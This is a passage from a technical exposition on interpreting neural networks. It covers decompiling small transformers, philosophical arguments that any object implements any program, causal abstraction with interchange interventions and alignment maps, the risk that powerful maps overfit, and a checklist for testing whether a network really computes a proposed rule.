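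Decompilation also failed on the copying network until late in its training. At step 1,400 the network copied 99.9 per cent of short lists and 81 per cent of the longest ones, but no program passed the test. By then the network was probably already using something close to its final procedure. To pass, a program has to match the network's errors as well as its successes, and errors on long lists may follow no simple pattern.

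Huang and colleagues checked this possibility with six networks that were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but poor at the longest. When the researchers required a match only at the training lengths, the assumption about layer normalisation held for three networks. The other three still failed almost completely. This is better evidence that these networks had no short program of this kind even for inputs they handled well, although they could still have had one that relies on layer normalisation.

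All of these networks were small GPT-2-style transformers with at most four layers, and they encoded positions in a way that most current language models no longer use. A language model also learns grammar, facts and thousands of tasks together, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe all of that. They think it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, since language models also have induction heads, but they have not tried to extract any. Arithmetic would be a hard place to start if the models they examined rely on many separate heuristics.

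## Checking that the rule is in the network and not in the interpretation

A decompiled program passes if its output matches the network's on 90 per cent of test inputs, but two systems can agree on every input and still work differently inside. A stronger claim is that the program's intermediate steps also correspond to states of the network. To check this, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the program's variables, but with a sufficiently elaborate mapping, almost any network can appear to run the program.

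### The rock and the wall

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object, even a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it. A simple example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because its surroundings keep affecting it, so we can label its conditions in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 as s₁ to s₇. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, exactly as the machine does. With other definitions, the same seven minutes become a run of a different machine.

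In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture first published in 1990, Searle (2002) similarly claims that some pattern of molecular movements in a wall has the same structure as the word processor WordStar. By the usual definition, the wall is therefore running WordStar. Searle concludes that computational states are "assigned to the physics" rather than discovered in it. Both arguments rely on a lenient definition of running a program, which *Computation in Context* (2024) spells out. By this definition, an object runs a program if some dictionary exists under which changes in the object mirror the program's steps.

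Chalmers replies that the dictionary must also hold for states the object could have been in. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that the dictionary doesn't cover. And if, in the machine's table, state C also leads to state D, something in the rock must correspond to C and would have to lead to something that corresponds to D, even if neither ever occurs. Putnam's dictionary covers only one run of the machine. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with a weaker claim, that over a limited period every such object still goes through the same sequence of states as the machine on that run. That is too little to be useful to someone studying a network, because a recording of the activations on one prompt fits countless programs.

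Chalmers also found that this reply isn't enough. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings can meet the stricter condition for any machine that takes no input. Even with inputs, a device that always outputs 0 would count as running a program that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way, if the device had a dial and recorded its inputs. Chalmers therefore requires the machine's state to have several parts, each in its own region of the object and each affecting the others as the program specifies. An object could still meet this requirement without really running the program by copying its entire history into every part. But with three parts it would have to triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger.

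Chalmers warns that the requirement is still ineffective if an arbitrary dictionary lets someone read the value of each part from the state of the whole object, because the parts are then no longer separate. Neural network researchers need dictionaries that come close to this, because a network often spreads one variable over many neurons.

### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

To test whether a rule is in the network and not in the interpretation, a researcher can put the network into a state it did not reach on its own and see what it does next. Causal abstraction is a test of this kind. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

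Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. To test this, we run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activations that supposedly hold s with those from a run on 5, 1, 1. In the algorithm, the same swap replaces s = 3 with s = 6, so the network should output 6 + 3 = 9. Other hypotheses about what those activations hold predict other answers. Researchers call this kind of activation patching, which tests a precise prediction, an interchange intervention.

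| What the swapped activations hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| a + b | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| b + c | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| a alone | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| The whole total | 7 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, across many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The score needs a baseline because guessing gives 50 per cent on a task with only two equally common answers.

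The variable s may not have a neuron of its own. Suppose the network has two units, with

`h₁ = 2s − c`

`h₂ = s + 2c`

`out = (h₁ + 3h₂) / 5`

The network correctly outputs s + c. Its two units hold 3 and 9 on the inputs 1, 2, 3, and 11 and 8 on the inputs 5, 1, 1. Replacing s in the first run with its value from the second, 6, should change the output to 6 + 3 = 9. Copying the first unit from the second run gives 7.6, and copying the second unit gives 5.4, so neither unit holds s. But we can calculate s and c from both units together, using s = (2h₁ + h₂)/5 and c = (2h₂ − h₁)/5. If we translate the first run's units into s and c, replace s with 6, and translate back, the units hold 9 and 12 and the output is 9.

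The function that does this translation is the alignment map. In practice nobody knows it beforehand, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which trains the map until swaps made through it produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of arithmetic in Llama, describes a common version, in which the map picks out a few perpendicular directions and the swap changes only the activation vector's components along them.

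### When the map does the computing

Training the map makes it possible for the map, and not the network, to carry out the algorithm. Consider a network whose weights add all three numbers in a single step:

`h₁ = a + b + c`

`h₂ = a + b − c`

`out = h₁`

By this layer, the network has finished the sum without using a + b as an intermediate step, and no later step uses h₂. Yet the map s = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and c = (h₁ − h₂)/2 passes the test. On 1, 2, 3, h₁ and h₂ are 6 and 0, and on 5, 1, 1 they are 7 and 5. Replacing s on the first input with 6, its value on the second, and translating back gives h₁ = 9 and h₂ = 3, so the output is 9. The score would be 100 per cent over any number of pairs, because the translation back to h₁ adds c to the new s.

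*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a logic circuit with the same feature. Ablation exposes the problem in this example, because setting h₂ to zero leaves every ordinary answer unchanged, whereas in the earlier network it would ruin them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this can go. If the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then under five assumptions *every* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *every* network that does the task. (The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally make.) The assumptions are:

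1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third matter most. Since a layer still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input and compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap. Some activations lead to that answer, so the map can produce them when it translates back. Building such a map requires complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

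The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it, so they also tried to train such maps. One task used sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a map. Bob gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights, and the map was itself a neural network that can be run backwards.

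With this map, models of every size reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy before any training, when their weights were random and they could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The 31- and 70-million-weight models never learned the task, and training lowered their scores. Because the score can be perfect for random weights and can fall with training, it does not measure what a network has learned.

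A smaller network gave similar results. Its task was to decide whether two pairs of items are both matched or both unmatched, so the answer is yes for "circle, circle; star, star" and for "circle, star; square, moon". A powerful map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on random weights, where guessing gives about 50. But no map did better than about 50 per cent for another algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too weak for that algorithm.

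### What a linear map assumes

A linear map only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results, so it cannot compute whether two items match, for the same reason that a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or. If a linear map recovers a variable for "the first pair matches", the network must already have done the nonlinear part of the comparison. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model got better at the task, while a powerful map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training.

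But using a linear map does not guarantee that the rule is in the network. Sutter and colleagues found that the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. In the three-number example, a linear map produced a false result because addition is a linear operation. A map is safe if it is too weak to perform the step that the researcher credits to the network, so how weak it must be depends on the algorithm.

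The restriction also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store each variable along particular directions in the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the matching task in which no set of individual neurons corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but rotating the activations revealed the variables. They know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has been shown to need a non-linear map. The circles that represent numbers in language models are not an exception, since a linear map can swap the whole plane containing a circle without computing the angle.

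Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence by using a vector's direction to represent a symbol and its length to represent the symbol's position. A linear search could miss a variable stored this way, so a low score does not show that a network lacks the algorithm.

Another restriction is to avoid training a map, as *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does. This method simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms, and the remaining activations are the variables of the simplified version. Because the map is not trained, it cannot learn the task, but the method also cannot find variables that are spread over many neurons.

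Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify mixing as the cause of the problem. Suppose two units hold the bits x₁ and x₂, and we re-describe them as y₁ = (x₁ XOR x₂) and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, but "set x₁ to 0" becomes "copy y₂ into y₁". The instruction no longer sets one variable to a fixed value, because x₁ depends on both y₁ and y₂.

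They assume that a network's activations divide into blocks, one for each concept, and work out which re-descriptions are certain to preserve this arrangement. We can re-describe the contents of each block in any reversible way, linear or not, and move the units around, as long as we keep track of which units belong to which concept. Any re-description that mixes blocks in some other way breaks at least one possible abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact. This makes Chalmers's demand for separate parts precise. It doesn't show where the blocks in a trained network are, which is the hard part.

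### Many explanations for one small network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

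Researchers looked in two ways for an explanation of how a network computes exclusive-or. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that compute exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and then for ways to read each neuron in such a circuit as a logic gate. Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building exclusive-or from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

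| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute exclusive-or perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of ways to read a circuit as logic gates | 535.8 |
| Combinations of a circuit and a reading | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches between the two algorithms and groups of neurons | 159 |

There are so many readings partly because an activation can take several values, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on inputs of 0 or 1 outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. A reading of a circuit is valid if the choices for all its neurons are consistent with each other, and with several neurons, many combinations are.

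Méloux and colleagues tested only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed, and both had perfect matches. When they enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

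These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can have a backup copy, in which case both explanations are true. The ambiguity also shrank when they trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, which suggests that some of it comes from giving a network more neurons than its task needs. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so these results may not apply directly to them. But the ambiguity remained in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

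Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask why one extra neuron would justify rejecting an entirely different explanation. They see two main options. Researchers can accept several explanations as long as each one predicts and controls the network's behaviour, or they can require more, such as a causal reason for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

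### What makes an explanation informative

Geiger and colleagues accept the result that looks most damaging. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever any alignment map exists, however complicated, because we can use the map to control the network. But they argue that not every such statement explains something. If we cared only about one fixed list of inputs and outputs, they argue, we could hardly ask for more than a map. But we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training.

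Their example is a child who does the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child judges whether the shapes match, judges whether the faces match, and then compares the two judgements, we should expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too, as long as the child can tell them apart. A map that only works for shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

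Sutter and colleagues' own results support this standard. When they trained a powerful map on some names and tested it on others, it scored low. The map had learned the particular names it was trained on instead of a variable that works for any name.

Predicting new cases can also be a reason to prefer an algorithm that fits slightly less well. If a network adds correctly except on one pair of numbers, an algorithm with that mistake built in will match it perfectly, much as "quus" fits someone's past additions. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for instance because it is more likely to predict new cases, or because the larger system tends to correct the mistake. Searle would probably object that the choice of algorithm then depends on the researcher's interests, and to some extent it does. But whether the algorithm predicts the network's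 next thousand answers is a fact about the network, and interpreting a rock as running WordStar gives no such predictions about the rock.

Because many explanations of a network are possible, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way without first deciding how they work. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

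To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always are, and 1 if they are only half the time, because the two networks are then indistinguishable by this measure.

Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers they had built to run known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries, and they made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01.

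They also compared language models on the task of choosing between two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. The average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models resembled certain GPT-2 models more than expected. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that works in the same way.

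This does not remove the need to restrict the map. Sun and Toneva point out that if every alignment map is allowed, any network can fit any interpretation, and the definition becomes trivial. Their test measures similarity between activations with linear functions, so it relies on much the same assumption as a linear alignment map. A high score also doesn't show whether the networks share a general procedure or a collection of heuristics.

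### A checklist for a proposed rule

Causal abstraction can also test for an explicit rule if the proposed algorithm has separate variables for the parts of the rule. For the earlier instruction to reverse words with an even number of letters and extend the others, one variable could hold the condition and another the two actions. Replacing only the condition with the one from a prompt that says "odd" should then change which words the model reverses, but leave the two actions the same. This algorithm has to explain the results better than one with a single switch for the whole task, which has no separate condition to replace.

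The checks below use the simpler claim that a certain layer holds a + b.

| Check | What to do | What counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A simple map, fixed in advance | Choose the layer, the type of map and the number of directions before seeing test results. Ablate the directions that the map uses. | Only a more powerful map succeeds, or the ablation leaves ordinary answers unchanged. |
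| An untrained network | Train the same type of map, on the same data, for a copy of the network with random weights. | The untrained copy scores about as well. |
| Rival algorithms | Test b + c, a + c and the whole total with equal effort, using inputs for which they predict different answers. | A rival scores about as well in the same layer. |
| New inputs | Train the map on some numbers and wordings, and test it on others that the network can handle. | The score falls although the network's ordinary answers are still right. |
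| Predicted failures | Use the map to find inputs for which the layer holds the wrong value of a + b, and write down the wrong answers this should cause. | The network answers correctly, or makes different mistakes. |
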